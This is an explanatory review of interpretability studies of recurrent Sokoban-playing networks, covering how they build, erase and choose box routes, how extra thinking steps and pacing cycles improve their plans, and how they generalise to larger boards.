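The blocked end of a route determines which kernel erases it. On the backtrack level, the route grew from the target and failed at the end where the box would have to enter, so the forward kernel carries the negative values towards the target. A route that grows from a box fails at its far end, so the backward kernel carries the negative values back towards the box.

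To test whether the negative value at the wall causes this, the group replaced the activations on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. The failed route then stayed in place. At step 9, tick 1, the unedited network had found the correct route, but the edited network's route ran right, through the wall.

The pictures from the Cambridge agent don't show whether a network that switches to a better route compares whole routes or only applies local rules. On the backtrack level, the FAR.AI agent uses local rules. Each square responds to its neighbours and to the other directions on the same square, and the switch at D1 results from many of these small changes. The Cambridge examples are harder to explain this way. In one of them, the box's first route was open but would have cut off the agent, so a negative value at a wall can't explain why the network abandoned that route.

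FAR.AI had already seen something similar in a simpler network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an experiment from February 2023 that led to the Sokoban research. The network had learned to solve 9x9 mazes and was then given a 33x33 one. Its output at each iteration suggested that it marked dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, then spread both kinds of mark along the corridors. It marked a junction only after marks had arrived from all branches but one. The junction became positive if any of those marks was positive, and negative otherwise.

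That method works because the mazes have exactly one path between any two squares, so the path that remains after filling the dead ends is the solution. Sokoban levels often have several workable routes, and a network that only removed dead ends would keep them all. The network also needs to choose between routes, which it does through the competition between directions.

### The same edit on 512 levels

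The backtrack level is one specially built example, so Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit on steps of play from 512 levels. They looked for steps where the activation of a planned square fell by more than half just after a neighbouring square had become negative in the path channel, then changed the neighbour's activation to its absolute value. They counted the edit as a success if the planned square no longer lost activation.

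It succeeded in 85.1 ± 5.0% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 ± 3.3% in short-term channels (95% confidence intervals). If these are ordinary binomial intervals, there were about 200 long-term cases and 900 short-term ones.

The group attributes the gap to negative values serving more purposes in short-term channels, where they also take part in the competition between directions and in preventing deadlocks. For example, "right" may be fading on a square because "down" is growing there, while the neighbouring square is also negative. Making the neighbour positive doesn't affect "down", so "right" continues to fade and the edit counts as a failure. Long-term channels don't compete in this way, so when a planned square fades in one of them, a failed route is a more likely cause.

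The group expects excluding such cases would raise the short-term figure, but it did not exclude them. Moves the agent has just made may cause more failures, since the network also deletes those from the short-term channels.

The 85.1% may overstate how often negative values erase a route. Changing −0.6 to 0.6 removes a negative value but also adds a positive one, which the extension kernels then copy onto the planned square. This could keep the square active even if it had been fading for some other reason. In the backtrack level, a positive mark on the wall could likewise help the route continue through it. Setting the negative squares to zero would remove the erasing signal without adding support for the route.

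### When the longer route wins

When two routes for a box both reach the target, neither meets an obstacle that would erase it, and the network usually keeps the shorter one. The group suspected that this happens because routes grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one usually connects first, and its strong activations then suppress the other. This explanation is simpler than one in which the network keeps track of each route's length.

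If a route grows by one square per tick from each end, a seven-square route connects in four ticks and a 13-square route in seven. The shorter route would then have three ticks to suppress the longer one before the longer one was complete. Preferring short routes and preferring routes that connect early therefore lead to the same choice in ordinary play.

To separate them, the group built a level with two routes from the same box to the same target, a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, except for the last few squares before the target, and let the network continue from there.

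| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

When two squares were missing from each route, both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation and suppressed the shorter one. The group attributes the higher activation to the linear extension kernels. When one more square was missing from the longer route, the shorter route won.

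A network that counted the squares in each route, or applied a fixed penalty for each square, should have kept the seven-square route both times. Choosing the 13-square route lowers this agent's reward by at least 0.6 points, because it takes six extra pushes. Training penalised every step, but the resulting preference for short routes seems to depend on how fast the kernels extend them. How far a route still has to grow matters more than its total length, and when two routes arrive at the same time, the network keeps the one with the stronger activation.

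If this is right, a route's shape should matter as well as its length. Turn kernels are weaker than linear ones, so the network could choose a somewhat longer route that is mostly straight over a short one with many corners. It may have chosen the 13-square route in the tie for a similar reason, if that route's final stretch was easier to extend.

The evidence comes from one level, and only the first of the two trials distinguishes between the two explanations. In the second, the shorter route also had fewer squares missing, so both explanations predict that the network chooses it. The network could still be weakly biased toward short routes, with the stronger activation outweighing that bias in the first trial. One useful test would be to leave two squares out of the long route and three out of the short one, which should make the long route win by a wider margin. Another would be to repeat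 the tie on a level where both routes end in the same kind of straight stretch.

### What the kernels do not yet explain

The procedure explains how a box gets a route but not when the agent will work on that box. The agent sometimes makes some of the planned moves for one box, goes to a second box, and later returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues could not say how the network decides when to switch. None of the kernels described above determines which box's moves go into the short-term channels first.

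Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can also change the network's plan, even when it doesn't make a different plan optimal. Competition between directions might explain some of these changes. In the model with two equal routes, swapping the starting values of 0.52 and 0.48 would have made "right" win completely, and a small change to the board could reverse a near tie in the same way. This explanation is less convincing where one route was clearly better from the start.

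The account also doesn't show how the network would abandon a box's route if the agent couldn't walk to the side it must push from after a turn. A turn kernel extends the route around the corner without any sign that the agent can make this walk.

The group's informal notes suggest roles for several other channels. L1H9 seems to hold alternative routes as well as the chosen one, and disabling it makes solutions slightly longer on some levels. L1H25 seems to mark every possible path to a target and is "probably doing search" in the first steps. In L2H25, a single square stays negative during the first half of an episode and then rises steadily, so it may track elapsed time or the expected reward.

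It is also unknown how much of the agent's play the whole procedure could reproduce. The group tried to write the procedure as an explicit causal graph that could be checked against the network, and also tried pruning the network and searching for circuits automatically, but none of these methods worked well. Each successful edit tests one step, usually on a level built to make that step visible. Running a program that uses only the described steps on the same Boxoban levels as the network would show how many levels those steps are enough to solve.

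## How extra thinking steps change the plan and the success rate

The network needs time to build a plan. On the backtrack level, the FAR.AI agent took 12 ticks to abandon a blocked route and find the correct one, but it moves every three ticks, so it may push a box before its plan is finished. Experimenters can give it more time by adding thinking steps, in which they show the network the same board again and discard the move it chooses. The network keeps its memory between steps, so each thinking step adds three ticks of computation but no new information about the level.

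### Holding the agent still

Guez and colleagues were the first to test extra thinking steps, in 2019. They ran five trained DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels and replaced up to ten moves at the start of every episode with moves that did nothing. The share of levels solved rose by about 5%. Their ordinary LSTM showed no such gain, but it was a much weaker player and may have been too far from solving medium levels for a pause to help.

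Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment with the FAR.AI agent. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. The first version of the paper, from July 2024, gives the rates as 76.6% without thinking steps and 81.3% with six. This is a relative gain of about 6% and removes about a fifth of the agent's failures. The success rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

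In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues instead write that the 4.7% came from feeding the network the first board ten times. They seem to have merged two results. The 2019 experiment tested up to ten extra steps, and its text gives the gain as "about 5%". The 4.7% is the FAR.AI agent's own gain at six steps.

The net gain also hides some losses. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.87% of the levels that it had failed before, counted as a share of all levels, and failed 2.23% that it had solved. It therefore lost about one level for every three it gained. Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the different outcomes with three medium levels:

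- In one level, the agent without thinking steps pushes box C one square to the right. Then, while pushing box A to its target, it cuts box B off from its own. With thinking steps it deals with A first, which leaves room for B and C, and it solves the level.
- In another, the agent succeeds either way, but without thinking steps it walks back and forth several times before it pushes anything. With them it goes straight to the first box.
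- In the third, thinking steps make the solution slower. The agent starts with box B and then has to walk back for the other three.

The researchers don't explain the drop beyond 16 steps. It may happen because a long pause is unlike anything in the network's training. The FAR.AI agent has no action for standing still, so in normal play the board stays the same only when the agent walks into a wall or a box that won't move. Its plan might also decay during a long wait, much as some of the Cambridge agent's routes faded over many steps when the experimenters had removed the agent from the board.

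### What happens to the plan during the pause

Bush and colleagues made the Cambridge agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan with the 1x1 probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. Macro F1 rose with the number of ticks, both for the labels of the agent's moves and for those of the box pushes. The main measurement used the top layer, but the plan improved in all three layers.

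While the agent pauses, its future route stays the same, so the correct labels don't change and any rise in F1 must come from a change in the network's state. In normal play, the decoded plan could also get more accurate just because less of the level remains to be predicted.

Part of the rise may still come from the probes. They were trained only on the cell state after the last tick of a step, so they might be less accurate after the first or second. Comparing only ticks 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 avoids this problem, since each ends a step.

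A probe's F1 score also counts correct predictions of pushes that ruin the level, so the rising F1 shows only that the network is completing and settling its plan. The success rates show that the result is usually better.

Taufeeque and colleagues applied the box-directions probe to the FAR.AI agent and found that the decoded plan grew longer and more accurate over the thinking steps. They measured the plan's length both by counting all squares where the probe predicted a push and by following the arrows from each box until the chain broke, then adding up the chain lengths.

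The two measures change by different amounts when separate pieces of a route join. Suppose a box needs ten pushes, and the network has marked the first four squares from the box and the last four before the target. The count is eight, but the chain from the box is four squares long. When the network fills in the two missing squares, the count rises from eight to ten, while the chain grows from four to ten. A plan built from both ends should therefore show sudden jumps in chain length on individual levels, although an average over many levels would smooth them out.

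A network without memory can't improve its plan in this way. The FAR.AI group's ResNet computes everything afresh from each board, so it produces the same numbers when shown the same board again. Its decoded plan also did not improve during an episode.

### How far a route grows in one step

Three layers of 3x3 filters can spread a mark at most three squares per tick, or nine per step. The encoder gives routes a small head start because its combined filter reaches four squares in each direction.

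The routes on the 20x20 backtrack level came fairly close to this limit. By the fourth tick they covered 7 to 10 squares from each end, compared with the 12 that the layers alone would allow. That is roughly two squares per tick from each end, or six per step.

At that speed, two ends growing towards each other shorten the gap between them by about 12 squares per step. Opposite corners of an 8x8 floor are 14 squares apart, so on an empty board the network could connect any box to any target in less than two steps. A winding route of 30 squares would take less than three. Extra steps let distant pieces of a route meet, but on boards this small, distance alone can hardly explain why the benefit continues up to six thinking steps.

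Correcting routes is probably the slower work. It took 12 ticks on the backtrack level, and on the level with two equally good routes, the network took until the sixth tick to settle which way the box would go. A level that required both corrections in sequence would take 18 ticks, the number that six thinking steps provide. The exact match is a coincidence, because each figure comes from a single level that the group built for other purposes, and one of those levels is much larger than a Boxoban board. But the figures do suggest that a few corrections in sequence could use up several thinking steps, while simple growth could not.

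Turns add to the delay because the turn kernels are weaker than the straight ones. With four boxes on the board, changing one route can also create a conflict with another, and the network can begin to resolve that conflict only once both routes are in place.

The Cambridge group's Cutoff levels are an extreme case, since the agent solved none of them without a pause. The agent starts one square from the box at the corridor's entrance, so it can make the fatal push on its first or second move, after three to six ticks. In that time, the network would have to plan a push for the box at the far end, trace the agent's path back through the corridor, detect that the nearer box would block this path, and choose a different push for that box. By marking the corridor's entrance with the agent's direction, Bush and colleagues meant to put the network in the state it would reach once its plan had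 extended back from the far end to the entrance.

### Which levels benefit

If thinking steps help by giving the network time to finish its plan, they should help most on levels with long solutions and on levels where an early push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues found both patterns. The levels that the FAR.AI agent solved only with more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions.

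On levels where placing the first box can block the rest of the solution, the agent without thinking steps placed that box on a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than it does on average. With six thinking steps, it avoided this mistake.

Four thinking steps give the network 12 ticks, which is similar to the time it took to correct its route on the backtrack level. But the steps must provide more than a short delay, because even without them the agent takes more than six steps on average before it places its first box, which already gives the network at least 18 ticks. The researchers infer that the network uses the extra time to work out a more complete solution, and that this changes what the agent does. They are "moderately confident" that extra thinking helps mainly by preventing the agent from accidentally making the level unsolvable.

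Thinking steps also helped the smaller DRC(1,1), which runs a single layer once per move, but its results complicate this account. With them, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth earlier on the levels it solved, so it finished sooner. Its decoded plan also improved during the pause. However, the levels it solved with more thinking steps did not have longer solutions.

We would expect the opposite if the main limit were how fast routes grow. DRC(1,1) spreads information through its filters by only one square per step, so a pause should help it most on long levels. The FAR.AI group concludes that DRC(1,1) has limited capacity for planning. It has 32 channels of hidden state, compared with 96 in DRC(3,3), and perhaps it can't keep a long plan in them however much time it gets. Its probe scores suggest the same, with an F1 of about 60% during thinking steps, compared with 84%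 for DRC(3,3).

### Why A\* finds different levels hard

The number of thinking steps the agent needed on a level was at most weakly related to how hard the level was for an ordinary search program. Taufeeque and colleagues measured that difficulty by the number of nodes A\* expanded on the level, where a node is one arrangement of boxes and player.

A\* works through arrangements in order of

$$f = g + h$$

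where $g$ is the number of moves made so far and $h$ is an estimate of the moves still needed. The group's estimate added up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. Before A\* can return a solution of length $L$, it has to expand every arrangement it can reach with $f$ below $L$. The node count therefore depends heavily on how far the estimate falls short, and on how many arrangements are possible along the way.

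Suppose two boxes are each three squares from target T, and the only other target is ten squares from both. Adding each box's distance to its nearest target gives an estimate of 3 + 3 = 6 pushes, but one box has to go to the distant target, so the boxes need at least 13. This underestimate makes A\* try a great many arrangements. Extra floor space adds more, since the player can stand in more places and each one counts as a separate arrangement.

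Neither feature should make a level hard for the network in the same way. The network doesn't list arrangements one at a time, and its kernels act on every square at once, so a large open area requires no additional ticks. In one example, the Cambridge agent took about five ticks to resolve a conflict between two boxes heading for the same target. Conversely, a level might be easy for A\* because it has few possible arrangements, but the agent could still fail it by making a hasty first push.

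The lack of this relationship is good evidence that the network's computation does not resemble A\* with this estimate, but the network could still be searching in some other way.

### When the ability appears in training

The network acquires the machinery for settling on one route very early. Taufeeque and colleagues examined saved copies of the FAR.AI agent, called checkpoints, from throughout its two billion training steps. For each one they averaged the weights that connect the short-term box channels for a direction to themselves ($s$) and to the channels for other directions ($x$). In a winner-takes-all mechanism, $s$ should be positive and $x$ negative. They combined the two into one score:

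$$\frac{s - x}{|s| + |x|}$$

For the first 10 million steps, both averages stayed near zero and the score was about −1. The score then rose quickly, reaching +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The weights kept growing in magnitude afterwards, to about 0.5 for $s$ and −0.2 for $x$.

This change was less abrupt than the score suggests. The score is at its maximum of 1 whenever $s$ is positive and $x$ is negative, however small they are. For example, $s = 0.01$ and $x = -0.01$ give 0.02/0.02 = 1, and the final weights give 0.7/0.7 = 1. The score therefore shows only that the signs were right by 19 million steps. The competition between directions may still have been much weaker than in the finished network.

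An early date is still plausible because DRC networks learn Sokoban quickly. Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved 80% of unfiltered levels after 20 million steps of training, while their ResNet solved 14%.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the Cambridge agent's stored plan and its benefit from thinking steps appear at the same point in training. They saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each checkpoint because the labels depend on how the agent plays, which changes during training. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium levels each checkpoint solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Checkpoints with higher probe scores tended to solve more of these levels, and the correlation was strong in every layer. The agent's ability to improve its decoded plan during thinking steps also emerged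 early, at about the same time as the gain in levels solved.

The correlation is weak evidence that the stored plan causes the benefit. The 50 checkpoints are far from independent observations, because they all come from one training run, and almost everything about a network improves during training. The probe scores would probably also correlate with the agent's success on unfiltered levels, or with the number of training steps. The result could still have counted against the hypothesis, because if the agent had benefited from thinking steps long before the probes could find a plan, the benefit would have needed another explanation.

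Another problem is that the researchers' count, as described, includes levels the agent solved only with thinking steps but doesn't subtract levels it solved only without them. Even a pause that only disturbed the agent's play would turn some failures into successes. The number of these lucky gains could rise early in training just because a better agent comes close to solving more levels.

Comparing the *changes* between successive checkpoints, or the final networks from many separate training runs, would remove much of the shared upward trend. An even more direct test would be to keep the stored plan from changing during the thinking steps and see whether the gain disappears. The edits on Cutoff levels tested the reverse by writing in part of a plan without extra thinking steps. Their success is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation is, but it was shown only on purpose-built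 levels and with the fully trained agent.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking steps in the FAR.AI agent as the difference in success rate between eight thinking steps and none. The benefit emerged within the first 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the total, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

The benefit on medium levels may have shrunk because the network left fewer of them unsolved, not because it became worse at using extra time. Without thinking steps, it solved 47.9% of these levels after 100 million training steps and 76.6% at the end of training, so the share that thinking steps could still help it solve fell from about 52% to 23%. The finished agent still fails on more than half of the hard levels, so thinking steps have much more room to help there. The researchers suggest that medium levels came to need less thinking as the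 network improved, and that the agent learned to take some of the time it needs by pacing before it pushes a box.

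## Why the agent walks in circles before it pushes a box

The FAR.AI agent often takes extra time even when no experimenter holds it still. It walks a few squares and returns to where it started, without touching a box, before it begins solving the level. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. It seems wasteful, because every step carries a penalty of 0.1 and delays all later rewards. Each move takes the agent between a "white" square and a "black" one, as on a chessboard, so it can return only after an even number of moves. The shortest cycle is therefore two moves, which carry a total penalty of 0.2 and give the network six more ticks.

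The researchers hypothesize that the agent paces to gain computing time, so that it can improve its plan before making a push it can't undo. The cycles could instead be accidental. Training may not have removed every useless habit, or the agent may set off on one route and turn back when its plan changes. It wasted six steps doing something like this on the level with two equally good paths to the box.

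### When a detour can pay

Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* when training on reward alone would favour actions that earn nothing and leave the world unchanged. In their model, an agent has an internal "thought state" as well as a position in its environment, and at each step it either acts or changes its thought state. Let $v$ be the return it expects if it acts now, and $v'$ the return it expects after one step of thinking. Thinking is better only if $\gamma v' > v$, because the delay discounts all later reward by a factor of $\gamma$.

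Sokoban adds the charge for each step, so the condition becomes

$$-0.1 + 0.97\,v' > v$$

Suppose $v = 3$ and solving the level earns 6 points more than failing it, which is about right for a 30-step solution. A two-step cycle is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return to about 3.4, which requires the chance of success to rise by nearly 7 percentage points. Even six forced thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by only 4.7 points on average. On unfiltered levels, the kind it trained on, the finished agent fails less than 1% of the time, so it has almost nothing to gain. Pacing on every level would therefore reduce its reward, and pacing can help only if the agent does it mainly where its plan is unusually poor.

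Hanna and Corrado also prove that an optimal policy never thinks, because it could immediately take the action it would have chosen after thinking. In their example, an agent in a row of ten positions starts with a bad policy and a good one, and can switch between them by thinking. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the good policy before moving. After four rounds it switches only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it never switches.

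A Sokoban network with 1.29 million parameters can't store the best first move for every possible level, so it may never reach the stage where extra computation is useless. Unlike the agent in their model, it also computes during steps that make progress, so a long walk to the first box gives it time to plan without adding steps. Pacing is useful only when the agent would otherwise have to push a box before its plan is ready.

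### How good the plan is when a cycle starts

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded the agent's cycles on medium levels. An agent that steps left and right several times keeps returning to the same squares, so they merged overlapping cycles into one. This left 13,702 cycles, most of which started in the first five steps of an episode.

The timing fits the hypothesis, since an early mistake can ruin the whole level. It also fits the rival explanation, because the plan changes most at the start, so an agent that turned back whenever its plan changed would mostly turn back then.

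The researchers next used the box-directions probe to measure the plan at the start of each cycle and during it. For comparison, they measured the plan at the same times in other levels, where the agent was not pacing.

| | During a cycle | Same times, no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan at the start | 51.13% | 68.13% |
| Change in F1 per step | +0.96 points | +0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

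A second measurement of the change in F1, on medium levels, gave 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them.

The difference at the start is the most informative result here. The agent paces when its plan is worse than usual for that point in an episode, which has to be true for pacing to be worth the extra steps.

The faster improvement during cycles is weaker evidence, because a worse plan has more room to improve. At the start of a cycle, the F1 score is 48.87 points short of perfect and rises by 0.96 points per step, or 2.0% of that gap. Without a cycle, it is 31.87 points short and rises by 0.60 points per step, or 1.9% of the gap. These shares are almost the same, so there is little sign that the network plans faster while the agent walks in circles. The hypothesis only requires the agent to avoid harmful pushes while the plan improves at its normal rate.

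The plan's F1 rises by only about two points on average during a two-step cycle, which leaves it well below the 68% found elsewhere. That average could come from a few large gains, for example where two halves of a route connect, and many cycles that changed nothing. The distributions for cycle steps and other steps also overlap considerably. Some cycles begin with a good plan and others fail to improve a bad one, so many individual cycles could be accidents.

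Cycles on a level the agent has already lost are a separate problem. After a deadlock, walking in a circle is penalized no more than any other move, and there may be nothing to gain by pushing. Taufeeque and colleagues had to exclude this kind of stalling, which would otherwise have looked like pacing with a bad plan. For a similar reason, Hanna and Corrado assume that their agent can always reach some reward, since otherwise it would be indifferent between thinking and acting.

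### Giving the agent the time in advance

If the agent paces to get computing time, it should pace less when given that time another way. Making it think for six steps at the start of each level removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces, mostly at the start of levels, and extra thinking steps removed about 60% of its cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues take this smaller reduction as a sign that more of its cycles are accidental.

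In a more precise test, the experimenters waited until the agent was about to start a cycle of $N$ steps and gave it $N$ thinking steps instead. They then compared its next moves with those it had made after the real cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the two sequences were identical for at least 30 steps, which is the length of a typical solution to a training level.

So in most cases the agent behaved the same way when it had the time without the walk. This suggests that it needed only the time, and didn't need to reach a particular square or see the board with itself in another position.

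After a real $N$-step cycle, the agent went the next $N$ steps without another cycle in 98.8% of cases, compared with 82.4% after $N$ thinking steps. Thinking steps are therefore a good but imperfect substitute for pacing. The network may use time slightly less well when the board is motionless.

*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, reports that 82.39% of cycles disappeared and says this "confirms" that the network uses the cycles to form a plan. That claim is too strong, because the check covered only the next $N$ steps, which is two moves for the shortest cycles. A cycle could have returned later without being counted.

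A more basic problem is that all the replacement results could occur even if the agent never paces to gain time. It might start walking before its plan has settled and turn back when the plan changes. Holding it still would then let the plan settle first, so the cycle would disappear and the agent would make the same later moves. The results show that cycles come from unfinished plans, but not whether training favoured cycles because they give the network time to finish those plans.

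### Would training have removed useless cycles?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training probably would have removed the DRC's cycles if they were useless, because their ResNet almost never walks in cycles after the same amount of training. But the ResNet has no memory, so if it returned to an earlier position, it would repeat the same cycle until time ran out. A cycle can therefore make the ResNet fail the whole level, while a short one loses the DRC only 0.2 points and delays it slightly. Training therefore put much more pressure on the ResNet to avoid cycles.

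The DRC's training record suggests that rare useless cycles could persist. Between one and two billion training steps, its average return on unfiltered test levels rose from 10.47 to 10.52. A useless two-step cycle on one level in four would lower the average return by the same 0.05 points. Training was still making improvements of that size, but very slowly.

The agent also has at least one kind of loop that is clearly unhelpful. On one training level, it pushes a box onto a target, pushes it off again to make room for a second box, and repeats this indefinitely. Unlike pacing, this loop involves moving boxes, and Taufeeque and colleagues say such cases are rare. But it shows that repeated behaviour doesn't always mean the network is making progress on its plan.

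### Retraining with a cheaper way to wait

The original agent can't choose to stand still, so the researchers trained new networks that could, at a penalty of 0.05 to 0.1 per step. They trained these networks for 800 million steps, with three random seeds.

When waiting carried a smaller penalty, the agents learned to wait more and walk in cycles less, but the total time they spent stalling stayed about the same. This is the best evidence that the time itself is useful to them. If stalling had no benefit, they would have earned the most reward by not stalling at all, since even the smaller penalty reduces reward.

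A smaller penalty gives the agent more reason to wait, but the effect is limited because waiting also delays later rewards. In the earlier example, where the agent expects a return of 3, one step of waiting at the full penalty must raise that return by 0.196 to be worthwhile. Halving the penalty lowers this to 0.144, a reduction of only about a quarter. The total amount of waiting could therefore stay fairly constant even if the agents were taking the penalty into account.

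The share of levels solved also fell from 70% to 60% when waiting carried a smaller penalty than moving. The agents stalled for about as long as before, so a lack of thinking time probably wasn't the cause. The smaller penalty may have slowed learning, because an agent that can't yet solve levels loses fewer points by standing still than by walking around. Over 120 steps, it loses 6 points instead of 12 at the lowest waiting penalty.

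Whatever the cause, the drop limits what the experiment shows about the original agent. The retrained networks learned under different rewards, for less than half as long, and played less well. They show that reward training can lead a network with this architecture to stall because stalling helps it. It is reasonable to infer that the original agent's pacing arose in the same way, but some of its cycles could still be an accidental habit.

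### Whether the pacing is deliberate

For a network trained only on reward, "deliberate" could simply mean that the behaviour exists because of what it achieves. The retraining experiment supports this reading.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a stricter test based on behaviour. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. The paper applies this test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so by this test it did not intend to collect the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its behaviour and so passed the test.

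For pacing, the outcome is extra computation before the first push. When the thinking steps guarantee that computation, the agent mostly stops pacing, so by this test it usually paces in order to get the computation. However, Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems can count as having intentions under their behavioural definition. An agent that turned back only because its plan was unsettled would also pass the test, since it would stop pacing once the plan had time to settle.

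"Deliberate" might also mean that the network keeps track of what it is doing. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle. It reached an F1 score of only 31.0%. A probe that always predicted a cycle would score 12.8%, which implies the agent was in a cycle on about 7% of the steps tested. The researchers conclude that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle, although a linear probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form.

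The agent could pace usefully without any such representation. It would only need a learned tendency to step away and come back while its plan has no complete route from a box to a target. The network wouldn't have to weigh the drawbacks of waiting against the benefits, because training would have strengthened the tendency only if it helped overall. One could test this by writing the missing part of a route into the path channels just before a cycle begins. If the agent then went straight to the box, that would show that the gap in the plan had caused the pacing.

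## Tests on larger boards and other networks, and a repeat by AI agents

The edits described so far involved two trained networks, mostly on boards no larger than those used in training. The stored plans, or the way the networks build them, could be specific to those two networks or to small boards. Several groups have since studied larger boards and other networks, though most of them decoded plans without editing them.

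### Running the network on a larger board

The FAR.AI agent can't play on a larger board because its output layers only fit a 10x10 one. These layers take the top layer's hidden state as a list of 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers, and each number has its own weight to each of the next 256 units. Each of these 819,200 weights is therefore tied to a particular square. A 13x17 board would produce 7,072 numbers, more than half of which would have no weights. The convolutional layers don't have this limit, because they apply the same small filters at every square.

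Taufeeque and colleagues therefore removed the output layers and chose the moves with a much smaller probe. For each direction, it reads the top layer's 32 numbers at every square on the last tick and scores how likely the agent is to move that way next. By then the network has written its next move across the whole board, in the pooled-next-action channels, so every square carries the answer. The group combined the scores from all the squares into a single score for each direction $a$:

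$$S_a = 1.21\,\text{mean}_a - 0.06\,\text{max}_a + 0.21\,\text{share}_a + b_a$$

Here $\text{share}_a$ is the share of squares with a positive score, and $b_a$ is a constant for that direction. The agent makes the move with the highest $S_a$. The formula works on a board of any size because the mean has by far the largest weight, and an average over 400 squares is on the same scale as an average over 100. The whole replacement has 135 parameters.

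The group fitted the formula on 3,000 Boxoban levels to match the moves of the original output layers. Its moves matched theirs 83% of the time on those levels and 77.9% on medium validation levels. At the lower rate, about six or seven moves in a 30-move solution would differ. The adapted network still solves many levels, so most of these differences must be harmless, such as walking to the same square by another path. But some of its failures on large boards may come from the new probe rather than a bad plan.

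### Levels designed for people

The group tested the adapted network on levels collected by Borgar Þorsteinsson, which vary widely in size and number of boxes. The network had 1,000 steps per level instead of the usual 120.

| Level size | Levels | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side longer than 10 squares | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

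The network trained only on boards up to 10x10 with at most four boxes. The largest levels it solved had three to four times as many squares and boxes. We would expect this if it builds routes with local rules that work the same way everywhere on the board.

The success rate falls as the levels get larger, but size isn't the only reason. The network solved 14 of the 19 levels larger than 10x10 in the collection *Sokoban Jr. 1*, including one of 18x21, but none of 54 in *Howard's 1st set*. Its best result was 87%, on a collection made for children. In some collections it solved no levels, and the researchers themselves found those collections challenging. Many of the large levels are probably hard because of how their designers arranged the boxes.

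Two to four thinking steps helped a little in most collections. The network needed 128 to solve one level. It solved another with up to 16 but failed with 32 or more, so extra thinking can also ruin a plan that would have worked.

### Why long routes fade

To test size separately from other kinds of difficulty, the group built zig-zag levels, in which the agent must push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. These levels have long routes but require few decisions. The network solved them up to 15x15, which has five lanes, and failed on every larger one. On the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route.

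Thinking steps did not help at all on the larger zig-zags. This suggests that slow route growth is not the only problem, because enough extra time should then have let the routes connect.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause by looking at the path channels on a 40x40 version of the backtrack level. The activations weakened as a route got longer and died out after 10 to 15 squares. Training had only required the kernels to be strong enough for boxes and targets that were close together.

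In a simple model of this, each new square on a route gets 0.82 times the activation of the square before it. A route that starts at 1 is then down to 0.05 after 15 squares, too weak to extend further. If we multiply the weights by 1.2, the factor becomes 0.82 × 1.2 = 0.984, and the activation is still 0.79 after 15 squares and 0.38 after 60. The route still fades, but much more slowly. (The 0.82 is invented for illustration, and the real network's gates make the relationship less simple.)

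The group did essentially this to the real network. Without retraining it, they multiplied the recurrent weights, which update and maintain the hidden state, by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25x25 and the backtrack level at 40x40. The original network had solved the backtrack level at 20x20 but failed at 30x30. On much larger levels, the routes faded again.

Multiplying the weights by a larger factor, 1.4, did not fix this. The plan on the 40x40 level got stuck in a loop, and the network could not leave the loop to explore other paths. Activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and at random.

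The simple model suggests that this happens because multiplying by 1.4 raises the factor to 1.148, so activations grow from square to square until they reach their limit. A stray activation of 0.01, which would normally vanish, reaches full strength after 34 squares. The loop may also be hard to erase because it has no blocked end from which negative values could spread back, so every square can keep supporting the next.

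The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the multiplier that lets the agent solve the 40x40 level, but its appendix gives 1.2. The appendix is almost certainly right, because it describes the experiment in detail and includes a picture of the network failing on that level at 1.4.

This experiment changed the network's weights, whereas most of the others changed its activations. It is good evidence that the strength of the recurrent kernels limits how far a route can reach, but weaker evidence about the plan extension kernels in particular, because the multiplier also strengthened the competition between directions and everything else the recurrent weights do. When the group strengthened only the kernels of the path channels, the result was worse, so the other channels may also help maintain long routes. The group doesn't report how the stronger weights affect play on ordinary Boxoban levels or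 on the levels designed for people.

### Four more training runs

A network's internal structure can depend on its random starting weights, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained in the same way from different starting weights.

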